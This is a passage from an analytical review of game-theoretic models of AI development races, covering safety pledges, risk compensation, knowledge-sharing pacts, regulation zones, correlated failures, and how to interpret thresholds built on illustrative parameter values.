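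Unlike Tan, they also ask whether developers would sign the clause, which in their version takes effect only if everyone joins. For two developers with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 who don't yet know their capabilities, pledging the whole prize is worthwhile if they value donated money at roughly 60% or more of money they keep. Once capabilities are public, a smaller pledge is enough. If the capability gap is 0.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4 without a pledge. If developers value donated money at 60%, a pledge of 71% of the prize makes full safety the leader's best choice and raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.71. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize because it no longer has to risk a disaster to stay ahead.

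Bova and colleagues find that developers are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. But they acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay what it promised.

### Valuing defeat and disaster alike

In Tan's equations, losing to a safe rival is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −D. Some models give the two outcomes the same value. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, do so when they analyse agreements that rely on verification devices built into AI chips. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth U, and defeat and disaster are both worth 0. If a race ends in disaster with probability P, and the side that cheats first has a chance w of winning it, the agreement is stable when

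U(1 − P)w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and P = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie add that it is stable at any w once P exceeds 1/U, which is two-thirds here, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U, which is one-third.

They consider it unrealistic to value defeat and disaster equally, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and they expect that correcting this could make cheating more tempting. If defeat is worth 0.5, the limit on w falls from 0.74 to 0.61, as they expect. But leaving defeat at 0 and lowering the value of disaster has the opposite effect. The limit rises to 0.81 if disaster is worth −1, and if disaster is worth −3.5, no head start is large enough to make cheating worthwhile.

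The assumption does more damage in a comparison like Tan's. Suppose that losing to a safe rival costs a developer D, the same as a disaster. Waiting then costs rD however careful the rival is, and the gain from going first becomes

(1 − p)V − I + (r − p)D.

With p = 0.1, a larger D favours racing whenever the rival is more than 10% likely to deploy. Because D represents both the loss from defeat and the loss from disaster, increasing it then raises the expected loss from defeat more than the expected loss from disaster.

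## Adding a laggard who can learn and catch up

In most of the models so far, a laggard can cut safety to close the gap but can't wait, learn more and try again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives two states that option. In its model, making a technology safer can raise the joint risk, and a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

### Knowledge levels and versions

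Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both states can see. In every period, a state either waits or deploys any version of the technology numbered from 1 up to its knowledge level. Higher-numbered versions are more powerful. Full deployment means using the most powerful version the state knows how to build. A state with knowledge level 2 can also deploy partially, by using version 1.

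A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, and the race continues only in the last case. The disaster risk is δ₀ for full deployment and a smaller δ₁ for partial deployment, in which a state's knowledge exceeds the version it deploys. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so waiting makes deployment safer but also gives the rival time to learn.

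In the paper's main example, the chance of moving up is 25% and δ₁ is 5%. One attempt then has these results:

| Knowledge | Version | Victory | Disaster | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% − δ₀ | δ₀ | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 95% − δ₀ | δ₀ | 5% |

If both states deploy, the one with the higher version acts first. If their versions are equal, a coin toss decides the order. The other state acts only if the first attempt achieves nothing.

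Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and disaster is worth −1. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with one subtracted from each, so e is the same rivalry parameter as before.

Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria. In a Markov strategy, a state's choice depends only on the two states' current knowledge levels, not on how they reached them. This rules out agreements that rely on punishing past behaviour. The equilibrium is perfect if each state's strategy is a best response from every possible situation, including those the equilibrium never reaches. Stafford and colleagues also consider only equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy and neither chooses at random.

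### How a safer technology can raise the joint risk

Suppose the leader starts at level 2, the laggard starts at level 1, and e = 0.3. Stafford and colleagues find that when δ₀ is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy fully at every stage. At about 17%, an equilibrium appears in which the laggard waits. At about 20%, a safer one appears in which the leader also waits, and both states deploy only partially if the laggard catches up.

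Solving the model with their parameter values gives the joint risk at each stage, and puts the second step nearer 21%:

| δ₀ | Leader | Laggard | If tied at level 2 | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | 10.7% |
| 17% | Full | Full | Full | 18.2% |
| 20% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9.7% |
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.7% |

Now suppose researchers halve δ₀ from 20% to 10%. The direct effect, if both states kept their old strategies, would be to lower the joint risk from 9.7% to 8.3%. But at 10% those strategies are no longer an equilibrium, because full deployment has become worth the risk at every stage. In the new equilibrium, the joint risk is 10.7%, higher than before the improvement. Researchers would have to lower δ₀ to about 9% to bring the joint risk back to 9.7%.

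This is risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. It also happened in the careful-or-hasty example when haste became less dangerous.

The second step comes from the tied race. If two tied states both deploy partially, the joint risk is 8.7%, and each state expects −0.087 − 0.913 × 0.15, or −0.224. A state that switches to full deployment acts first and expects −δ₀ − 0.014, so switching is better until δ₀ reaches 0.21. The leader's behaviour changes at the same point, although the risk from its own partial deployment has not changed. Waiting gives the laggard time to catch up, but being caught is less bad for the leader once tied states deploy only partially.

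Proposition 1 of the paper covers the tied race. If δ₁ is low enough and the chance that version 1 achieves nothing lies in a middle range, the lowest equilibrium risk rises with δ₀ up to a threshold, drops there, and then stays constant. In the example, it climbs to 22% and drops to 8.7%. Stafford and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for the pattern but don't claim that they are necessary. For a race that starts with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical computations instead of a proof.

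### Best cases

When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest joint risk. Their thresholds therefore show where safer behaviour is possible but not guaranteed.

At e = 0.3, full deployment at every stage remains an equilibrium until δ₀ is about 19%. So at δ₀ = 18%, the joint risk could be 9.4% or 19.3%, depending on what the states expect of each other. At δ₀ = 25%, the joint risk is 3.7% in the best equilibrium and 10.4% in another.

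The difference is larger once the states are tied. With δ₀ at 25%, the joint risk is 8.7% if both deploy partially and 26% if both deploy fully, and both outcomes are equilibria. Mutual full deployment remains an equilibrium in the tied race at every δ₀ the example allows, up to 50%. A rival that deploys fully acts first and ends the race 95% of the time, so a state that holds back rarely gets a turn and does little to prevent disaster. Tan's suicide region rests on much the same reasoning.

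### When safety research helps

Rivalry changes where the steps fall:

| | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ at which the laggard can hold back | 17% | 31% |
| δ₀ at which tied states can deploy partially | 21% | 34% |
| Joint risk just below the first step | 18% | 33% |
| Joint risk just above the first step | 9% | 11% |
| Joint risk above the second step | 4% | 8% |

In the computations, more rivalry never lowers the best-case risk, but it does make safety research more likely to help. Lowering δ₀ is certain to reduce the joint risk only if both states already deploy fully at every stage, because they then can't respond by taking more risk. Bitter rivals deploy fully at every stage over a wider range of δ₀.

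The joint risk also depends on which version becomes safer. With e = 0.3 and δ₀ = 20%, cutting the partial-deployment risk from 5% to 4% lowers the joint risk from 9.7% to 6.5%, because tied states can then settle for partial deployment. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that some researchers might do more good by working on less powerful versions. They also suggest that delaying the sharing of safety results until the improvement is large may sometimes be better.

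Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), Phil Trammell studies a single developer that chooses a level of capabilities C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much the developer prefers life without the technology to a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k, so once S exceeds k the probability of survival is

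exp(−(1 − k/S)).

With k = 1, a developer facing S = 1 deploys nothing and is certain to survive. Its probability of survival falls to 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because it leads the developer to start deploying. Trammell compares this to aircraft. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes.

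The result depends on there always being more to gain from further capabilities. If C can't go above 3, the developer reaches that limit at S = 4, and doubling S to 8 then raises the probability of survival from 47% to 69%. One commenter objected that AI developers aren't holding back much now, so they have little restraint to give up and safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought this could well change.

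Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* (2022) describes a related model of competing developers, by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others. In this model too, safety improvements always help once developers reach the limit of performance, but before then competition can cancel the benefit. Modeling Cooperation considers an outright rise in risk very unlikely in practice. Such a rise requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular success function.

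The jumps above are probably larger than they would be with more versions to choose from, because a state at level 2 that wants slightly more power has to go all the way from version 1 to version 2. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on having so few versions, since Trammell's developer can choose any level of capabilities and still ends up in more danger. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases, because measured safety efforts usually do some good and people take time to adjust.

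Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion about safety progress in their model of pacing. Let g be the speed at which the safety limit advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let both firms' profits grow at rate k when both develop at top speed. If the hazard is a constant λ above the safety limit, two firms that start at the limit do at least as well by pacing as by racing when

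λ ≥ (1 − g)k.

With k = 0.1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the required hazard from 0.05 to 0.02. Faster safety progress lets firms that stay within the limit advance faster, so they give up less by holding back. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a lower δ₀ improves only the reckless option. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can still be an equilibrium at low hazards, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

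### When a close race is safer

A laggard at level 1 can deploy only at the full risk δ₀, but if it catches up, it can deploy the same version at the lower risk δ₁. So if a laggard is desperate enough to deploy at the full risk, the race may become safer when it catches up. Roussel and colleagues' Subversion region also has a laggard that races alone. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who were behind chose unsafe moves more often.

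Let p be the probability that deploying version 1 ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. Stafford and colleagues call this low-tech performance. Their Proposition 2 says that the outcome depends on the product ep:

| Condition | Safer situation |
|---|---|
| ep ≤ 2δ₁ | Neither, since the risk is zero in both |
| 2δ₁ < ep ≤ τ | A clear leader |
| ep > τ | A tie |

The lower limit comes from the case where two states are tied. If both wait until one masters the technology, they have equal chances of mastering it first, so each expects −e/2. A state that instead deploys partially ends the race with probability p, which reduces its expected loss by pe/2 but adds a disaster risk of δ₁. Waiting is therefore at least as good when ep ≤ 2δ₁. The upper limit, τ, is where the laggard stops waiting, and it has no such simple formula.

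The proposition requires δ₁ to be low enough, δ₀ to lie in a middle range, and learning to be either slow enough or fast enough. These conditions are sufficient for the pattern but not necessary. When they hold, a tie is safer if and only if ep > τ. Because neither e nor p can exceed 1, both must be above τ, so a laggard with little enmity or no chance of success is not dangerous in this way.

For this result, the paper's illustration uses slow learning (1% per period), δ₀ = 11%, δ₁ = 1% and a version 2 that achieves nothing 75% of the time. With p = 0.14, solving the model gives these best-case risks:

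| Rivalry | Clear leader | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| e = 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| e = 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

The laggard starts to deploy at about e = 0.79, which puts τ at about 0.11. Below that point, the closeness of the race hardly matters here, but above it the laggard makes the race six times as dangerous.

The "capable" laggard has only a 3% chance of winning with each attempt, and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. It deploys anyway because waiting is almost as bad for it as a disaster. At e = 0.9, its expected payoff is −0.88 if it always waits and −0.84 if it keeps deploying.

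Like Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues leave out states that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, since they restrict e to values below 1. If e were 1 or more, a laggard certain to lose would have no reason to avoid disaster.

The pattern does appear outside the conditions of Proposition 2. If δ₁ is high enough, tied states don't deploy until one has mastered the technology, so a tie carries no risk, whereas a desperate laggard may still create some. If both δ₀ and δ₁ are low, everyone deploys fully at every stage, but a tie can still be safer because someone is more likely to master the technology before a disaster.

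Stafford and colleagues also find that both propositions still hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although a leader then loses one reason to hurry, which is to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. The propositions also hold with more than two states. With three states and middling values of e and p, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. The results are similar when no knowledge level is perfectly safe.

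A third country might conclude that it should help a desperate laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this conclusion too generally, since reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better. Widening the gap too little to make the laggard give up could also leave it in the dangerous position.

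### Trading knowledge for restraint

In the example with e = 0.9, even the leader would be better off if the laggard caught up. Its expected payoff would rise from −0.51 to −0.49, and the laggard's from −0.84 to −0.49. A leader might therefore share knowledge without asking for anything in return. In their companion paper, Stafford and Trager ask when a leader would share knowledge in exchange for restraint.

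Two states do research to build a stock of basic AI knowledge. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. Research costs money and sometimes causes failures that harm both states. Basic knowledge also benefits the state that holds it in every period, and a leader gains more from knowledge that the laggard lacks.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. Any breach ends the pact for good and starts a race. The states' choices depend on past breaches, so the pact is not a Markov equilibrium, and an analysis like Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's would not find it.

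The laggard is unwilling to join the pact if the gap is small, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If the gap is large, the leader may be unwilling to share, because it would probably win anyway. In one example, the pact is an equilibrium only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. The laggard would break it at a gap of one, and the leader would break it at three or more.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect and give four conditions that are jointly sufficient for it: discoveries are frequent enough, basic knowledge yields a moderate payoff, any single discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high. When all four hold, the pact is an equilibrium if and only if the gap is in the middle range. They base this result partly on numerical computations.

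The last condition is surprising because higher stakes usually make races worse. In the example, however, giving away one discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, and the leader accepts this loss only to avoid a race it might lose. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader no longer shares at any gap.

Not every version of the model requires the middle range. If the payoff from basic knowledge is low enough, any sufficiently large gap allows an equilibrium in which the laggard never does research, either because the leader shares or because racing isn't worthwhile. Stafford and Trager prove that a low enough payoff is both necessary and sufficient for this result. If the payoff is too high, no gap can prevent a race.

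The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out. But payments let the gap grow, so the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens and the leader may eventually stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will not agree. Sharing knowledge preserves the threat, so it can work in some cases where payments fail, particularly when basic discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. In other cases, only payments work.

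A pact can sometimes hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. Secret research still costs money, and a failure would expose it, so cheating may not be worthwhile when the breakthrough is distant or failures are likely. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule. Such a pact may fail through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new may have nothing left to share when a scheduled date arrives.

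Stafford and Trager compare the pact with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states were close enough to a bomb to demand something in return. The historian Dane Swango disputes this reading, arguing that the United States had not committed to such help when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared nuclear technology with states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give up the bomb.

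## Moving from each developer's threshold to the joint risk

A threshold specifies when one developer will be careful. To derive the joint risk, a modeller must also make an assumption about whose carelessness can cause the disaster, and this assumption differs across the models above.

### Three ways to add up the danger

Let rᵢ be the probability that developer i's technology is unsafe, which is one minus its safety level, and let wᵢ be its probability of winning. If only the winner can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues assume, the joint risk is

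w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

If every developer deploys and each can cause a disaster independently, the race ends well only if all the technologies are safe. The joint risk is then

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

In Polborn's model, where the least careful player sets the danger for everyone, the joint risk is simply the largest of the individual risks.

| Who can cause the disaster | Both at 20% | One at 20%, one at 5% | Five at 20% |
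|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Each developer, independently | 36% | 24% | 67% |
| The least careful developer | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The 12.5% figure holds only if the two developers are equally likely to win. If the careful one slows down and wins only 30% of the time, the figure rises to 15.5%. So when one of two developers cuts its own risk from 20% to 5%, the joint risk may fall by 12 percentage points, by 4.5 or not at all.

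The rule also affects how careful developers want to be. Take the race of Armstrong and colleagues in which nobody knows any capability, and suppose that each developer can cause a disaster even if it loses. A small cut in safety now adds danger in every race, not only in the races that the developer wins. Per unit of safety given up, the cost is a fraction 1/s of its expected payoff, and the gain is a fraction (e/µ)/(1 − e + e/n). They balance at

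s = µ(1 − e + e/n)/e,

or at full safety if this is above 1, instead of at µ/(en). With two developers and e = µ = 0.5, each raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.75. The joint risk falls from 0.50 to 0.44, even though two technologies can now fail instead of one. With five developers, safety levels rise from 0.2 to 0.6, but the joint risk goes up from 0.80 to 0.92.

In models that run over time, cumulative hazards add up. A 20% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.223, and two of them add to 0.446, which is again a 36% risk. Gan tries two versions of this sum for competing AI laboratories. The main version divides a fixed industry hazard among the laboratories, so a newcomer changes the risk only by changing how fast everyone works. In his illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. In the other version, each laboratory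 brings its own hazard. Each does the most research when there are three laboratories and less as a fourth and fifth join, but the joint risk still rises with every addition. By Gan's formula, each of five laboratories does as much research as each of two, so the five together create two and a half times the cumulative hazard.

### When safety is better and when it is chosen

Developers may all prefer a safe race to a dangerous one and still end up in the dangerous one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) derives one threshold for the preference and another for the outcome.

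Two players race through W rounds of work. An unsafe player works s times as fast as a safe one (s is speed here, not safety level) and saves the cost of precautions. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the players split if they tie. A player that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p. Each round also brings some income, but in a short race the prize dwarfs it. The average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are then:

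| Own choice | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when ½ exceeds s(1 − p)/2, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

But if both are safe, a player that switches to unsafe play wins the whole prize instead of half. Mutual safety is an equilibrium only if ½ is at least s(1 − p), or

p ≥ 1 − 1/(2s).

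Han and colleagues don't give this second condition. They ask instead which behaviour spreads by imitation. Players from a large population race in pairs, tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try something different. Safe play counts as selected if a single safe player is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe player is to convert a safe one. This requires

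p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the three thresholds are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78. Safe play therefore needs a higher p to be selected than to be stable. At p = 0.7, two safe players have no reason to change, but a population that learns by imitation still drifts towards unsafe play.

The last condition comes from risk dominance. In a game with two choices, one is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to a rival who is equally likely to make either. The rows of the table add up to ½ for safe play and 3s(1 − p)/2 for unsafe play, and the threshold is where the two sums are equal. At p = 0.7, a player should play safe only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will. The required confidence falls to 50% at p = 0.78 and to 18% at p = 0.9.

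Mutual unsafe play is also an equilibrium at every p below 1, because a safe player that faces an unsafe one gets nothing. So no level of danger short of certainty guarantees safe play in the model. Risk dominance only predicts which of the two equilibria the players will reach.

Risk dominance gives a similar prediction for the earlier games. In the careful-or-hasty example with e = 1 and q = 0.8, both equilibria exist when d is between 0.375 and 0.6, and care becomes risk-dominant at d = 0.46. If developers follow risk dominance, the joint risk peaks at that value. For Roussel and colleagues' two equal states, a joint pause can hold from C = 1.59, becomes risk-dominant at C = 2.92, and must hold above C = 8.86.

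How much to trust these predictions depends on who is racing. Han and colleagues simulate a hundred players whose payoffs are averaged over many races. A handful of laboratories in a single race for transformative AI can't see which strategy wins and then copy it. They may still reason similarly if they have no idea what a rival will do, since even odds are then a natural guess.

### What widens the gap between the two thresholds

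Han and colleagues divide the possible levels of danger into three zones. When s = 1.5, the "compliance zone" lies above 0.78, where players choose safety without regulation. The "dilemma zone" lies between 0.33 and 0.78, where safety would be better for both players but imitation favours unsafe play. The "innovation zone" lies below 0.33, where speed is better for both players and imitation favours it, so a rule that enforced safety would make them worse off.

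The dilemma zone contains two different games, a prisoner's dilemma below 0.67 and a coordination game above it.

**One prize or many.** The innovation zone exists because Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round. An unsafe winner finishes in W/s rounds, so its prize counts s times as much. This makes sense if the winner can start another race immediately. If there is only one prize and delay doesn't matter, two safe players get B/2 each and two unsafe players get (1 − p)B/2 each, so mutual safety gives the higher joint payoff whenever p > 0. Mutual safety is then an equilibrium once p reaches ½ and risk-dominant once p reaches ⅔, whatever the speed advantage. The two-choice game of Fernández Domingos and Han uses total payoffs, which is why its threshold of 0.515 was close to one half.

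**More teams.** With N teams, a lone unsafe team takes the whole prize instead of one Nth of it. The threshold at which safety is jointly better stays at 1 − 1/s, but mutual safety is an equilibrium only from 1 − 1/(Ns). Han and colleagues put the selection threshold at 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N. For s = 1.5:

| Teams | Safety jointly better | Mutual safety an equilibrium | Safety selected |
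|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

**Shared disasters.** So far, a disaster ruins only the player that caused it. Han and colleagues also let it hurt a safe rival, and find that the short-race thresholds do not change. This offers limited reassurance, because a disaster in their model can only wipe out what a player has earned, and a safe player that faces an unsafe one has already lost the prize.

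They also leave the payoff of two unsafe players unchanged, which fits a single disaster that strikes both at once. If the two can instead fail independently and either failure ruins both, as in the formula that turned 20% into 36%, two unsafe players keep their winnings with probability (1 − p)². Safety is then jointly better once p reaches 1 − 1/√s, or 0.18. Mutual safety is still an equilibrium only from p = 0.67, because a player who breaks it faces a safe rival, and safe play becomes risk-dominant at 0.71. The change therefore mostly extends the dilemma zone downward, adding levels of risk at which players race although they would jointly prefer safety.

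In a long race, income from each round matters more than winning. In Han and colleagues' example, two players share an income of 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and nobody monitors the players. Two safe players then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe players earn 2(1 − p) each, so safety is jointly better above p = 0.5. Han and colleagues also include a conditional player, which starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move. By their formula, imitation favours this strategy over unsafe play from p = 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, players would therefore take precautions even though they would earn more without them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

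Without monitoring, this conclusion depends on an error in the payoff table. Against an unsafe opponent, the conditional player is unsafe in every round but the first, yet the table assigns it no risk of disaster. Including that risk raises the conditional player's threshold to 0.5, which is also the point where safety becomes jointly better, so the reversed dilemma disappears.

Where players are likely to be caught, selection can favor safety even when it is not jointly better. If an unsafe player has a 50% chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's income, safety is jointly better only when the danger p is above 0.33. But selection favors always being safe at any p, because a safe player takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught. "Jointly better" here counts only the players' own payoffs. Including harm to anyone outside the race would lower the danger at which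 safety is better for everyone.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate the same race on networks, where each player competes only with its neighbours. The zones barely move on a square grid, but when a few players have many connections, unsafe play becomes less common at almost all parameter values, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could sway a whole industry by influencing a few well-connected firms.

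### More firms, or more resources for each firm

In Han and colleagues' model, a new team lowers the other teams' chances of winning the prize but takes nothing else from them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead fix the industry's total resources and divide them among more firms. As the number of firms grows, a larger share of the resources goes to speed and a smaller share to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does.

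Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) why firms still race when there are more of them than the critical number, above which AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With fewer firms than that same critical number, it also lowers the risk of doom, but with more firms it raises that risk.

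A small model with the same ingredients reproduces the reversal. Each of N firms has resources R and puts a fraction y of them into speed. It reaches AGI at the rate Ry, and if it gets there first, the result is doom with probability y. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, doom costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at a rate r. In equilibrium, the risk of doom is:

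| Firms | R = r | R = 10r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

A firm puts resources into speed to win now rather than stay in the race, so its choice depends on how much staying in the race is worth. More resources make AGI arrive sooner. If AGI's arrival is good for the average firm, staying in the race becomes more valuable, so each firm has less need to win now and can put more into safety. If its arrival is bad for the average firm, staying in the race becomes less valuable, and each firm shifts towards speed.

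With three firms, each has a one-third share in a 75% chance of a safe outcome, which exactly offsets the 25% chance of doom, so neither the arrival date nor resources matter. If doom is D times as bad as victory is good, the critical number of firms in this small model is 2 + 1/D. If D is 10, the critical number is 2.1, so a third firm is already enough to pass it.

Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when two firms compete and safer when six do, though it would delay AGI in both cases. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

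Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also expect rivals to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. After a small act of restraint by one of three laboratories, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, and the joint risk falls by less than it would if they kept their pace.

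### Technologies that fail together

Multiplying the safe probabilities assumes that one developer's failure tells you nothing about another's. That is doubtful for AI systems built on the same few foundation models, which may share the same flaws. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, let two technologies, each unsafe with probability λ, have a correlation of ρ. The probability that at least one is unsafe is then

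λ(2 − λ) − ρλ(1 − λ).

At λ = 20%, the probability that at least one technology is unsafe is 36% for independent technologies, 28% for a correlation of one half and 20% for perfect correlation. The probability that both are unsafe rises from 4% to 12% to 20%. If a single failure is enough for disaster, similar technologies make the race safer as long as developers' choices stay the same. Similar technologies make the race more dangerous if society could cope with one failure but not with two at once.

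The choices do change, however. In Choi and colleagues' model, each of two firms can deploy immediately or spend the first of two periods testing. A safe technology earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs its owner L, and the firm can withdraw it after one period. If one firm deploys a safe technology in the first period and its rival follows in the second, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

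Suppose that testing reveals every flaw, and that λL is larger than 1 − λ, so deploying untested technology loses money on average. The two firms together would do best to wait. But deploying first also brings a reward, which with both periods weighted equally is

(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½).

The product of the first two factors is the probability that both technologies are safe, which is when a head start over the rival is valuable. If the reward exceeds the expected loss, λL − (1 − λ), early deployment is dominant. If the reward is less than half that loss, waiting is dominant. In between, either both firms deploy early or both wait, because firms that deploy together share the market and so each bear only half the loss.

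With λ = 20%, L = 4.5 and k = 0.65, the expected loss is 0.10. If the technologies are independent, the reward is 0.096, so the firms can settle on waiting, and with perfect tests the joint risk is then zero. Once the correlation passes one-sixth, the reward exceeds the loss and both firms deploy early. Perfect correlation lowers the joint risk of early deployment to 20%, from 36% for independent technologies, but it also removes the equilibrium in which both firms wait.

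When tests are less reliable, correlation can have the opposite effect, because each firm can learn about its own technology by watching its rival's. Suppose the two technologies are certain to be alike, the risk is 60%, L = 1, k = 0.6 and a test catches 75% of unsafe technologies. If both firms wait, each expects a payoff of 0.07. If only one deploys, it expects 0.04, while its rival, which can watch before deciding, expects 0.16. Neither wants to go first, although their combined expected payoff would rise from 0.14 to 0.20 if one did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. They find that as the technology becomes riskier, firms first deploy too early, then experiment too little, and finally reach a range where waiting is best both for each firm and for the pair.

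"Too little" here means too little for the firms' joint profits. An early deployment is useful as an experiment only because the firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does more harm. If the first failure were irreversible, nobody could use what it revealed. Even when withdrawal is possible, Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do enough harm to society, welfare is usually highest when neither firm deploys early. In that case, each firm's reluctance to go first benefits society, and correlation is dangerous mainly where tests are good and a head start is valuable.

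## Reading a threshold when the parameter values are illustrative

Almost every number in the preceding sections is illustrative, meaning that a modeller chose it to show how a model works and nobody has measured it. A threshold based on such numbers can still be informative, but how far to trust it depends on the claim it is used to support.

### Can happen, always happens, is happening

One set of parameter values is enough for a model to show that something can happen. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with C = 3 each prefer to pause if the other does, which refutes the claim that racing always serves a state better. The counterexample works even though nobody knows the real value of C. To dispute it, a critic would have to reject the model's structure or argue that no plausible values come near the example.

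Showing that a result always holds requires a proof, because simulations can miss exceptions. Gan finds that when each laboratory brings its own hazard, the joint risk rises with every laboratory added, from one to five. Gan calls this a numerical result, not a theorem.

Showing what is actually happening requires measured parameter values. Abraham and colleagues write that incentives will "continue to be aligned with accelerated development" until countries build ways to coordinate. Their condition separates a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game, but they put no numbers into the one-round version, so it cannot be used to determine which game the United States and China are playing. Their claim is defensible only because joint acceleration is an equilibrium in both games, so if both countries are already accelerating, neither has a reason to stop alone.

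A single discussion can mix results that hold for any parameter values with results that depend on the values chosen. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip firms including OpenAI and Nvidia joined in September 2026, will not slow the race in his model. The accord is a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits, and it sets no limit on speed. His conclusion follows from the algebra alone, because nothing in the accord changes what a laboratory gains by speeding up. He also calculates that if every laboratory raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. That figure depends on all his parameter values. Data are needed to tell whether real laboratories are in the race he describes.

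### Where each number comes from

The next step is to list the parameters and note whether each is measured, surveyed, assumed or fitted. For the model of Roussel and colleagues, the list is short:

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from a safe win | 1 | Normalised |
| Risk when racing, 1 − s | 15% | Surveyed, with some judgement |
| Noise, σ | 0.1 or 0.2 | Assumed |
| Winner's advantage, W | 1 or 0.7 | Assumed |
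| Capability gap, Δ, and cost of disaster, C | A range | Left open |

None of these parameter values is measured. The 15% has the most support, but even that support is loose. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, survey results in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on a similar scale, and an earlier survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. This evidence could support any value from 5% to 31%.

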